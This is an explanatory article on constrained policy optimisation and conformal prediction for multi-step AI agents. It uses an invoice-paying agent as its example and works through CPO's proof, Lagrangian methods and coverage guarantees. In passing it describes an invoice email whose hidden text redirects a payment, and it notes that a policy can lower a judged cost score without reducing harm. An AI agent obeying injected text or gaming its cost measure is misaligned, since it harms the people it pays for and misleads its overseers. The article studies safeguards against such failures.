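# Constrained policy optimisation and conformal prediction for multi-step AI agents: guarantees, tests and limits

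## Agents, costs and the two kinds of guarantee

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database or moving a robot's arm, and observes the result of each before acting again. It is usually built around a language model or another neural network. Constrained policy optimisation and conformal prediction are two ways to keep such a system's errors within a stated bound. Constrained policy optimisation is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It rewards the agent for doing its task while trying to keep the expected harm or expense below a ceiling. Conformal prediction is applied after training and does not change the model. It uses past cases with known answers to turn the model's best guess into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

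The methods come from different fields. Constrained training is based on a model of decision-making that Eitan Altman set out in 1999. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied that model to neural networks through an algorithm called CPO. Conformal prediction comes from statistics. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), Vovk and colleagues gave its mathematical framework in a 2005 book.

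### An agent that pays invoices

An agent might read a supplier's invoice, identify the supplier in the company's records and make the payment. Its pipeline would have three stages, with one component for each. A run may take dozens of steps, each a single action such as opening an attachment or querying a table. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a similar task, in which an agent must match six supplier invoices line by line against purchase orders and goods receipts, and post only those that match in full. When the agent first reads a certain receipt, a correction for rejected units arrives, and an invoice that would have matched no longer does.

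An early mistake changes what later stages work on. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which an agent handles a $45,000 invoice using an outdated written procedure. Current policy sends anything above $25,000 to the procurement department, but the old procedure does not. The agent looks up the vendor and finds a flag for procurement review, but ignores it because the procedure never mentions it. It then accepts the purchase order because the amounts agree, though procurement's approval is still pending. Taken individually, both later checks succeed. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes the general pattern, in which an early mistake disturbs the state of the task and makes further mistakes more likely.

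If each of three stages is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of runs. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) opens with the same calculation for stages that each carry a 90% guarantee. If the errors are not independent, the figure can be anywhere from 70%, when no two errors occur in the same run, to 90%, when all three always occur together.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) models the chance of success after t steps as pᵗ, where p is the accuracy of one step. The success rate therefore falls to s after about ln s / ln p steps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of an error-free run at about 69 steps; at 99.9%, that point comes at about 693 steps. The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, errors are independent and the agent never repairs an error. But Sinha and colleagues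 found that language models err more often when the preceding text contains their own errors, although recent models that reason before answering did not show this effect. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found no general, empirically validated theory of how performance degrades with length.

### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

An agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose its next action. It maps each state (the agent's situation at that moment) to a probability for every available action. Chen and colleagues distinguish the policy from the harness, the surrounding software that runs tools, stores memory and retries failures. The distinction matters for any bound on cost, because putting the same policy in a different harness changes the states it encounters and so may change its expected cost.

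One run produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), the full sequence of states and actions. For the invoice agent, it starts with the incoming email and ends with the bank's reply. Each step has a reward R, which measures progress on the task, and a cost C, which measures harm or expense. Reward might be 1 for each invoice the agent settles correctly, and cost might be the dollars it sends to a wrong account. A reward or cost at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later amounts count less.

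A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts these pieces together. In the notation of Achiam and colleagues, the problem is to find the policy that

maximises J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d.

E stands for expected value, the average over every trajectory the policy might produce. Trajectories vary because the starting situation, the agent's choices and the world's responses all involve chance. The number d is the cost limit. There may be several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is feasible if it stays within all of them. The problem must also include reward, because an agent that never pays anybody incurs no cost and so stays within any limit.

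Discounting can make a limit look stricter than it is. In the invoice task, the harm comes at the end, when the payment is made. If that is step 20 and γ = 0.9, a loss of 1,000 dollars counts as about 122 dollars in the sum. Where runs have a fixed end, designers can avoid this by setting γ to 1.

### Prediction sets, coverage and exchangeability

For only the stage that identifies the supplier, suppose the company has a calibration set of 99 past invoices, kept out of training, whose suppliers the staff have confirmed. For any invoice, the model assigns each supplier on file a confidence between 0 and 1. A nonconformity score measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) starts with a simple score, one minus the model's confidence in that candidate.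 The true suppliers' scores on the 99 invoices determine a threshold, which is roughly the 90th percentile of those scores if the target is 90%.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. A new invoice arrives with "Northgate" at the top, and the model assigns a confidence of 0.5 to Northgate Paper, 0.4 to Northgate Packaging and the rest to other firms. The two Northgates score 0.5 and 0.6, and every other firm scores at least 0.9. The prediction set includes all candidates that score at or below the threshold, so it contains both Northgates.

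Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the right answer. With α for the tolerated failure rate, the guarantee is

P(right answer is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − α.

The coverage guarantee holds however poor the model is, but a poor model yields large prediction sets. A set that lists every supplier on file always contains the correct one but doesn't help identify it. Set size can also determine what the agent does next. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a robot goes ahead when the set contains one option and asks a person when it contains more. An invoice agent built the same way would send the Northgate case to a clerk.

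The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case into any other order leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption. So does taking invoices at random from a single pile without putting them back, even though those draws are not independent. Informally, nothing about the new invoice may mark it as the new one. The assumption fails if suppliers change their templates after calibration, or if a fraudster composes an invoice to fool the model. An agent's own actions can also break it. Ren and colleagues point out that a robot's action at one step influences what it observes at the next, so the steps of a run are not independent draws from a fixed source.

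### A policy's cost and a set's coverage

A cost limit and a failure rate can both be "5%" and have little to do with each other. A CMDP guarantee applies to a policy and keeps its total cost, averaged over runs, at or below d. A coverage guarantee applies to a procedure for making sets and bounds how often those sets omit the true answer. The agent may well choose and pay the wrong supplier from a set that contains the right one. If the set omits the right supplier, there may still be no cost, because the bank may reject the payment.

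Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, comes closer to limiting cost because it bounds the expected value of a chosen loss instead of the miss rate. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of an invoice in an email whose hidden text redirects the payment to a new account. The loss is 1 when untrusted text has changed a field against the user's intent and the system lets the value through, and 0 otherwise. Calibration chooses a threshold that caps the expected loss. This is still not a cost limit in the CMDP sense, because calibration adjusts a filter around the agent rather than the agent's policy, and the loss covers one field of one tool call, whereas J_C adds up cost over a whole run.

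Conformal methods can also apply to whole runs, but the event that the guarantee covers has to change. Kotte defines joint coverage as the right answer being in the prediction set at every stage of the same run. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between covering individual predictions and covering a sequence of them.

### Averages, single runs and single cases

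Guarantees about the same object may hold on average, for every run, or for every case. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety condition for a policy. Here are four of them, with invented figures for the invoice agent.

| Condition | Formula | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[ Σ γᵗCₜ ] ≤ d | Losses average at most 10 dollars a run |
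| Chance of any unsafe state in a run | P(some sₜ is unsafe) ≤ δ | At most 1 run in 100 contains a wrong payment |
| Total cost in every run | P( Σ γᵗCₜ ≤ d ) = 1 | No run loses more than 10 dollars |
| Cost at every step | P( Cₜ ≤ d ) = 1 for every t | No single step loses more than 10 dollars |

The CMDP limits expected total cost. Suppose one agent loses 10 dollars in every run, and another loses 10,000 dollars in one run out of a thousand and nothing in the others. Both lose an average of 10 dollars per run, so both meet this condition. The first agent also meets the condition on every run but fails the condition on the chance of a wrong payment, while the second does the opposite. *Saute RL* (2022) calls a problem with the every-run condition an almost surely constrained MDP, where "almost surely" means "with probability 1".

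*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of harm, though with a suitable cost the first implies the second. Suppose each wrong payment has a cost of 1, without discounting. The expected number of wrong payments per run is then at least the probability that a run contains any, because each such run contains one or more. Keeping the expected number to 0.01 therefore keeps the probability to 1%. But keeping the probability to 1% does not keep the expected number to 0.01. If 1% of runs contain five wrong payments each and the rest contain none, the expected number is 0.05.

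Coverage raises a similar problem. The standard guarantee is marginal, so it holds on average over new cases and over the calibration sets that the company might have drawn, but the company draws only one. For independent draws and a 90% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues report that actual coverage varies around the target with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and about 1 point with 999. A slightly stricter threshold can guarantee the target coverage for all but a small, chosen share of calibration sets.

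An average over cases can also hide poor results for one group. Suppose 90% of invoices come from regular suppliers and the set covers 95% of those, but only 45% of invoices from new suppliers. Overall coverage still meets the 90% target, even though fraud is most likely among new suppliers. Rahman and colleagues make the same point about the fields of a tool call. If one field in ten is a payee, a 1% limit on violations across all fields still allows violations in 10% of payee fields. Separate thresholds for each group or type of field fix this, provided each has enough calibration cases.

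Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage for each individual case without further assumptions about the distribution must give uninformative sets. This is because the calibration data will not contain the new case's exact input, so they cannot rule out unusual outcomes at that input.

A guarantee about whole runs does not necessarily hold in every run. Joint coverage of 90% applies to whole runs but is still an average, so up to one run in ten can have a miss somewhere, with no indication of which ones.

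### What proofs and tests can establish

The evidence on these methods ranges from theorems to deliberate attempts to make the methods fail. A proof shows that a bound holds for every system that meets the stated assumptions, but not that a given system meets them. Mestres and colleagues prove bounds on constraint violation during training and also run their method on a humanoid robot and a drone, but they acknowledge that the version they ran does not meet some of the assumptions.

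Simulation can fill part of that gap. Researchers can run a policy thousands of times and count every collision to learn whether an algorithm, with its practical approximations, stays within its cost limit. The result holds only for that simulator and cost function. With language models, the cost is less certain because no sensor can measure harm in text. A person or another model has to judge it, and a policy may lower the score without reducing the harm.

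Tests under attack or distribution shift, where the cases in use differ from those in calibration or training, deliberately break a theorem's assumptions. They can show how much protection remains when the theorem no longer applies, but only against the attacks and shifts tested. In keeping with this limit, Rahman and colleagues use the word "certificate" only under exchangeability or after fresh calibration. When they apply a frozen threshold to shifted data, they report "empirical budget compliance".

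## The proof behind Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO trains a policy in rounds. In each round the agent runs its current policy, and the algorithm uses the recorded trajectories to choose a slightly different policy for the next round. The intermediate policies matter because a real robot or payment agent incurs costs while it learns. Lagrangian methods, which raise a penalty while cost exceeds the limit, aim for a policy that meets the limit once training has settled. CPO aims to meet the limit at least approximately in every round, which Achiam and colleagues call "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration".

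The algorithm must predict how a new policy will behave before running it, using data from the old one. The proof bounds the error in that prediction.

### From advantages to a difference in cost

Let π be the old policy and π′ the new one. The value V_C(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onwards under π. The advantage A_C(s, a) is the change in that expected cost if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards:

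A_C(s, a) = E[ C(s, a, s′) + γV_C(s′) ] − V_C(s)

Here s′ is the next state. A positive cost advantage means that the action has a higher expected cost than the old policy's usual behaviour. In each state, the advantages average to zero over the old policy's choices.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that links two policies through these advantages. They stated it for rewards, but it holds equally for costs:

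J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ A_C(sₜ, aₜ) ], averaged over trajectories of π′

The proof starts by replacing each advantage in the sum with its definition. After discounting, the term γV_C(sₜ₊₁) from one step cancels the term −V_C(sₜ₊₁) from the next, leaving only the costs and −V_C(s₀). The costs average to J_C(π′), and V_C(s₀) averages to J_C(π) because the starting state doesn't depend on the policy.

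Suppose a run of the invoice agent has two steps and no discounting. The agent first either checks the sender's address or skips the check. If it checks, the run has a cost of 0. If it skips, it then pays either the right account or a wrong one, and a wrong payment adds a cost of 1. The old policy skips the check in 10% of runs and then pays wrongly half the time, so its expected cost is 0.05. The new policy skips the check in 30% of runs and then pays wrongly 80% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.24.

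Under the old policy, skipping the check raises the expected cost from 0.05 to 0.5, an advantage of 0.45, while checking has an advantage of −0.05. The new policy's average advantage at the first step is therefore 0.3 × 0.45 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.10. After a skipped check, the two payments have advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, so the new policy's average advantage is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30. The new policy reaches this second decision in 30% of runs, so the identity gives 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.19, which equals the new policy's expected cost of 0.24 minus the old policy's 0.05.

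### Using the old policy's states

The weight of 0.3 in that last sum is the problem, because it is how often the new policy reaches the risky state, but in a batch of runs from the old policy that frequency is 0.1.

The algorithm can easily correct for different actions within a recorded state by weighting each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Correcting for different states is harder because it requires multiplying the ratios of all earlier actions in the run. If each ratio is 1.1, the product after 100 steps is about 13,800, and a few trajectories would dominate the average. The alternative is to run every candidate policy, including the unsafe ones, and measure the results.

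*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, the algorithm on which CPO is based. TRPO uses a simpler approximation of the difference between the new and old policies, taking actions from the new policy but keeping the old policy's state frequencies. In the invoice example, this approximation gives 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.13, while the true difference is 0.19.

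The missing 0.06 is the product of two changes: the new policy reaches the risky state 20 percentage points more often, and its expected cost there is 0.30 higher. If the new policy moves only half as far, to skipping 20% of checks and then paying wrongly 65% of the time, both changes halve and the error falls to a quarter of its size, 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. The substitute is therefore reliable for a small enough update, but as Schulman and colleagues point out, this alone doesn't establish how small the update must be.

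For long, discounted runs, the state frequencies become

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s under π).

The factor 1 − γ makes these weights add up to 1. The substitute then predicts the new policy's cost as

J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_C(s, a) ], with s drawn from ρ_π and a from π′.

### How large the error can be

Write Ā(s) for the average of A_C(s, a) over the new policy's actions in state s. The exact formula averages Ā(s) over the new policy's states and the substitute averages it over the old policy's, so the error is

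1/(1 − γ) · Σ [ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)] · Ā(s), summed over all states.

Let ε be the largest absolute value of Ā(s) over all states. The error is then at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total shift in state frequencies, Σ |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)|.

Achiam and colleagues next bound the shift by the difference between the policies themselves. They measure that difference in a state by the total variation TV(s), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Their lemma is

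Σ |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[ TV(s) ], with s drawn from ρ_π.

TV(s) is the smallest possible probability that the two policies choose different actions in state s. Once their actions differ, every later state may differ too, and the later steps have a total discounted weight of γ/(1 − γ) relative to the current step. The factor of 2 appears because the sum counts both the frequency that some states lose and the equal frequency that others gain.

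The average on the right is over the states the old policy visits, which are the ones in the recorded data. Kakade and Langford's earlier bound applied only to new policies that mix the old policy with another in fixed proportions. Schulman and colleagues extended it to any pair of policies, but their bound uses the largest divergence in any state, which cannot be determined from a batch of samples.

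One conversion remains, because trust-region methods usually measure change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a given state, this is the sum of π′(a|s) · ln[π′(a|s)/π(a|s)] over actions. Pinsker's inequality states that TV is at most √(KL/2), and the average of a square root is never larger than the square root of the average. Putting the pieces together, the true cost of the new policy exceeds its predicted cost by at most

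√2 · γε/(1 − γ)² · √(average KL).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up cost over roughly that many steps, and the other from the fact that one changed action can alter the states at roughly that many later steps.

### The update and its worst case

The most direct use of this bound is to add it to the predicted cost and require that the sum stay at or below d. Achiam and colleagues describe such an update, with a matching penalty on the reward. If the old policy meets the limit, the update always has a solution, because keeping the old policy makes both the predicted change and the penalty zero. The solution's expected cost is then at most d, and its expected reward is no lower than the old policy's.

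Achiam and colleagues did not use this penalised update, because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the penalty is about 700 times the square root of the average KL. A policy with one unit of room under its cost limit, and no predicted change in cost, could move by an average KL of only about 0.000002. In their experiments they allowed 0.01, about 5,000 times as much.

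CPO replaces the penalty with a fixed trust region. From the old policy π, it chooses the π′ that

maximises E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ d

and average KL between π′ and π ≤ δ.

The symbol A without a subscript is the reward advantage. All three averages use the old policy's states, so the state frequencies stay fixed and the cost condition is linear in the new policy's action probabilities.

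Any policy that meets these conditions has a predicted cost of at most d, and the error bound limits how far the true cost can exceed the prediction. Substituting δ for the average KL gives the worst-case theorem:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J_C(π′) | The new policy's expected discounted cost over a whole run |
| d | The cost limit |
| δ | The largest average KL divergence that one update may introduce |
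| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 |
| ε | The largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards |

The theorem measures the excess over the limit d separately for each update, so excesses do not add up over thousands of updates. It applies whenever the update has a solution, even if the old policy was slightly over the limit.

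A similar bound applies to reward, which can fall by at most √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)², with ε computed from reward advantages. The proof relies on the old policy being a permitted choice, so that the chosen policy's predicted reward is at least as high as the old policy's. When the old policy is over the cost limit, it is not permitted, and the algorithm may have to give up more reward than this bound to get back under the limit.

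### The bound in numbers

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, √(2δ) is about 0.141 and 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the allowed excess is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 under any policy. With d = 25, the bound is informative only if 1,400ε is below 75, so ε must be below about 0.05. At ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a cost of at most 39. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 165, which is above the maximum possible cost of 100.

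The value reaches 0.1 if the update raises the chance of an immediate one-unit loss by 10 percentage points for just one kind of email, however rarely that email arrives.

The trust region does not prevent this, because it limits the average change over states while ε depends on the worst state. If the KL is 1 in states that make up 1% of the agent's experience, and the policy stays the same everywhere else, the average KL is only 0.01. In those states, an action's probability could rise from 10% to about 69% in a single update. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of construction in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* to prove that no function of the average divergence can bound the maximum.

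Even a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state allows a large relative change in the probability of rare actions. An action's probability can rise from 50% to about 57%, or from 0.1% to about 0.8%, which is eight times as high.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. In the table, δ is 0.01, the cost per step is at most 1, and the limit is a quarter of the largest possible total cost.

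| γ | Largest possible total cost | Cost limit d | Allowed excess | Bound is informative only if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.5 | 13ε | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 25 | 1,400ε | 0.054 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 50 | 5,600ε | 0.027 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 250 | 141,000ε | 0.005 |

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments. In one experiment, a simulated point collected apples among eight bombs, which cost 1 each, under a cost limit of 0.1. The total cost could not exceed 8, so the theorem was informative only for ε below about 0.0014. When the bound is uninformative, costs may still stay within the limit, but this has to be shown by measurement because the theorem doesn't rule out failure.

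In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) extend CPO's bound from the average cost to the chance of a high cost. They note that the bound loosens near γ = 1 unless δ shrinks too. Keeping the same allowed excess when γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999 means dividing δ by about 10,000.

Part of this weakness comes from the proof technique. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the reward version of the bound diverges as γ approaches 1, even after it is multiplied by 1 − γ to turn totals into per-step averages. Yet the true difference between two policies' per-step averages stays finite. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, observe that TRPO and its relatives perform best at discount factors close to 1, where the bounds do not justify them. They replace one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with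 a finite coefficient that reflects how quickly the effect of a changed state dies out. However, this coefficient depends on the new policy, which nobody has run yet. *ACPO* (2023) derives a separate bound and algorithm for limits on long-run average cost.

The problem is worse for agents built on language models. CPO's bound is infinite if γ is 1, which means late losses count in full. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) describes γ = 1 as the effective setting for episodic language-model training, and proves that TRPO's guaranteed trust region then permits no change to the policy. A different analysis could still justify a positive step size.

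Li and colleagues calculate how far the predicted reward could be wrong for responses of fixed length, in which each step produces a token (a word or part of a word). The classical bound on this error grows with the square of the length. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each, it is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 if the total variation is also known to be small. Both exceed 1, so even the improved bounds guarantee nothing at these values. These results concern reward, but the cost bound relies on the same argument.

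### From theorem to program

No computer can solve the CPO update exactly for a neural network, so Achiam and colleagues solve an approximation around the current parameters. If x is the change in the parameters, the program

maximises gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b are the gradients of the predicted reward and the predicted cost, and c = J_C(π) − d is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit (negative if it is under). The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average KL. The predicted reward and cost are now linear in x, and the trust region is an ellipsoid. The solution is the point with the highest predicted reward that lies within the ellipsoid and on the permitted side of the plane marking the cost limit.

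The solution has the form x = (1/λ)H⁻¹(g − νb). λ sets the length of the step, and ν is the multiplier on the cost constraint, which is zero when the limit does not restrict the step. CPO computes both afresh in every round, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier from the previous round. With a single cost, λ and ν have an explicit formula.

The matrix H is too large to invert in practice. The policy that Achiam and colleagues trained for a simulated humanoid had about 9,000 parameters, so H would have about 81 million entries. They use the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, without storing H.

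The linear and quadratic models are accurate only near the current policy, so the proposed step may violate the limits they approximate. A backtracking line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet those limits. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same search in TRPO and explains that it recalculates the predicted reward and the KL divergence on the recorded data without these approximations. The search therefore catches errors from the approximations, but not errors caused by too small a sample or by the new policy visiting different states, because it reuses the old policy's data.

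Implementations add their own tolerances. OmniSafe, a software library that includes Constrained Policy Optimization, accepts a step whose measured KL is up to 1.5 times the target. For γ = 0.99 and a target of 0.01, this raises the worst-case excess from about 1,400ε to about 1,700ε.

Sometimes no step inside the trust region brings the predicted cost under the limit. In the approximate problem, the largest reduction within reach is √(2δ · bᵀH⁻¹b), so the update has no solution if c is larger than that. CPO then takes a recovery step,

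x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b,

which ignores reward and goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers predicted cost fastest. If the policy is 3 units over the limit and one step can remove 1 unit, recovery takes at least three rounds, and the agent exceeds its limit during all of them. The worst-case theorem does not cover these rounds, because its proof starts from a solution to the update. Tangri and Calliess use a recovery procedure with more tiers and acknowledge that none of them guarantees that the new policy meets their constraint.

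To leave a margin for all these errors, Achiam and colleagues also limit a stricter cost than the original. At each step, they add a second neural network's estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. They retrain this network in every round. Because the added term is never negative, a policy that keeps the stricter cost within d also keeps the original cost within d. No theorem specifies the size of this margin, which depends on the second network.

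### What the theorem assumes

The penalised update has a solution in every round only if the first policy already meets the cost limit. CPO has a weaker requirement, that some policy within reach of the current one meets the limit. A feasible starting policy ensures this only for the first round. After that, an update may exceed the limit by an allowed amount and leave the policy too far over it for the next update to have a solution. An untrained robot that hardly moves may well start within its limit, but an agent that starts by choosing payees at random probably won't.

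The cost function must also be correct, because the theorem bounds the expected total of whatever the designer records as cost. If the invoice agent's cost counts only payments to unknown accounts, a payment to the wrong supplier on file adds nothing to the total, and CPO could allow any number of these payments while fully satisfying the limit d.

The environment must stay the same between the recorded runs and the new policy's runs. The V_C terms in the identity cancel only if an action in a given state leads to the same next states, with the same probabilities, for both policies. A change in the software around an invoice agent or a new invoicing system at a supplier can violate this condition. The agent's expected cost may then rise even without a policy update. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) write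 that safe reinforcement learning methods generally assume a fixed environment. They tested several methods on tasks that included simulated robots losing and regaining a leg during training, and found that existing methods generally failed to keep costs down and retain earlier skills at the same time.

The theorem treats every average as exact, but the program estimates them from samples. Kakade and Langford included sampling error in their analysis of an earlier algorithm, where halving the error takes about four times as many runs. Schulman and colleagues left sampling error out for simplicity, and Tangri and Calliess note that CPO's bounds omit it, as their own do.

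The omission has practical consequences. Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of their advantage estimator substantially overestimated the cost gradient for the more complex robots, which led the algorithm to take unsafe steps. They found a better setting by trying several values.

The humanoid experiments in "Constrained Policy Optimization" used batches of 50,000 steps, or 50 runs if each lasts the full 1,000 steps. That is very little data for a rare and expensive failure. If an agent loses 10,000 dollars in one run out of a thousand, as in the earlier example, a batch of 50 runs contains no loss about 95% of the time. If an update triples the risk, the average loss rises from 10 to 30 dollars a run, but the next batch still contains no loss about 86% of the time, in which case the estimated cost is zero.

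## Proofs for other constrained methods, and what an average cost limit permits

CPO solves a constrained problem in every round. A Lagrangian method instead turns the cost limit into a penalty, leaving an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem that any standard algorithm can work on.

### Two alternating updates

The Lagrangian puts reward and cost into one number:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d]

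The multiplier λ is never negative and acts as a price, in units of reward, on each unit of expected cost. The method alternates between two updates. It first holds λ fixed and trains the policy to maximise L, which amounts to paying the agent R − λC at each step. It then holds the policy fixed and adjusts the price, with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[J_C(π) − d])

The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

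Suppose the invoice agent can follow either of two policies. The careful policy earns a reward of 10 at no cost, the fast policy earns 20 at an expected cost of 50, and the limit on expected cost is 25. Then L is 10 + 25λ for the careful policy and 20 − 25λ for the fast one. The fast policy has the higher L when λ is below 0.2, and the careful policy does when λ is above 0.2.

For any λ, the highest achievable L is at least the best reward within the limit, because any policy that meets the limit has an L at least as high as its reward. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this upper bound. In the example, the lowest bound is 15, at λ = 0.2. If the agent had to work the same way in every run, the best reward within the limit would be 10, and the difference of 5 is called the duality gap. If the agent may work fast in half of its runs, its expected reward is 15 at an expected cost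 of exactly 25, and the gap disappears.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs per step are bounded, some policy stays strictly under the limit (Slater's condition), and the search covers all policies, including those that act at random. The proof uses the fact that for any two policies, there is a third whose discounted frequency for each state and action is a weighted average of theirs. Its expected reward and cost are therefore weighted averages too.

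A neural network can't represent every policy, so the gap may reopen. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy to within ε in every state, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that most networks in use don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean and sometimes the variance of an action. Uncertainty about the environment can also open a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a range of possible transition probabilities, where the gap is positive unless the range contains only one value.

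### Why the last policy can break the limit

A zero duality gap means that the dual problem has the same optimal value as the original problem, but the company also needs a policy that meets the limit. At λ = 0.2, the fast policy, the careful policy and every mixture of them score 15, so knowing the correct value of λ is not enough to identify a mixture that meets it. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues also concerns the optimal value. It bounds how far the dual value is from the optimum after a number of updates, provided that each round of training comes close to the global maximum of L.

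In the example, the updates never settle. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.19, training produces the fast policy, whose cost of 50 is 25 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.215. Training then produces the careful policy, whose cost of 0 is 25 under the limit, so λ returns to 0.19 and the cycle repeats. If training stops after producing the fast policy, the company deploys a policy with twice the permitted cost.

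Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in a small monitoring task. An agent had to spend at least a third of its time in each of regions A and B, and as much time as possible in region C. Choosing evenly between the two available moves solves the task. If both multipliers are fixed at 1, every policy is optimal. With any other fixed multipliers, the best policy either stays permanently in A or B or spends half its time in C. In their runs the policy kept switching, and only the running average met the requirements.

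Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multiplier an input to the policy and continuing to update the multiplier after deployment. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability 1, although the agent may fall short for long stretches. The alternative is a mixture policy, which stores the policies from all rounds and draws one at random, but they consider the storage impractical for neural networks.

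### Violations that cancel during training

Many theorems about learning in a CMDP bound the total violation over K training runs, or episodes. The total can be defined in two ways:

with cancellation: Σ [J_C(πₖ) − d]

without cancellation: Σ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d)

Over 1,000 episodes, policies that alternate between costs of 50 and 0 have a total of zero by the first definition and 12,500 by the second. Their average cost of 25 meets the limit, but half of them exceed it, and a safe episode does not undo harm done in an earlier one, such as a car crash. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that all earlier bounds for efficient Lagrangian methods let low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones in this way.

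An earlier algorithm had removed the cancellation but required a lot of computation. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved that its total violation grows no faster than about √K, so quadrupling the number of episodes, K, halves the bound on average violation. The 2024 method needs less computation. It adds a bonus for varied actions and a penalty on large multipliers, which together damp the oscillation. Its proven rate is much worse, at K^0.93, so halving the bound on average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

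That bound is probably pessimistic. Müller and colleagues simulated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps. The damped method converged, while the standard one kept violating the limit. Changing the standard method's learning rate made the oscillation faster or slower but no smaller. The damped method did well with settings found by trial, but with the theorem's settings it needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

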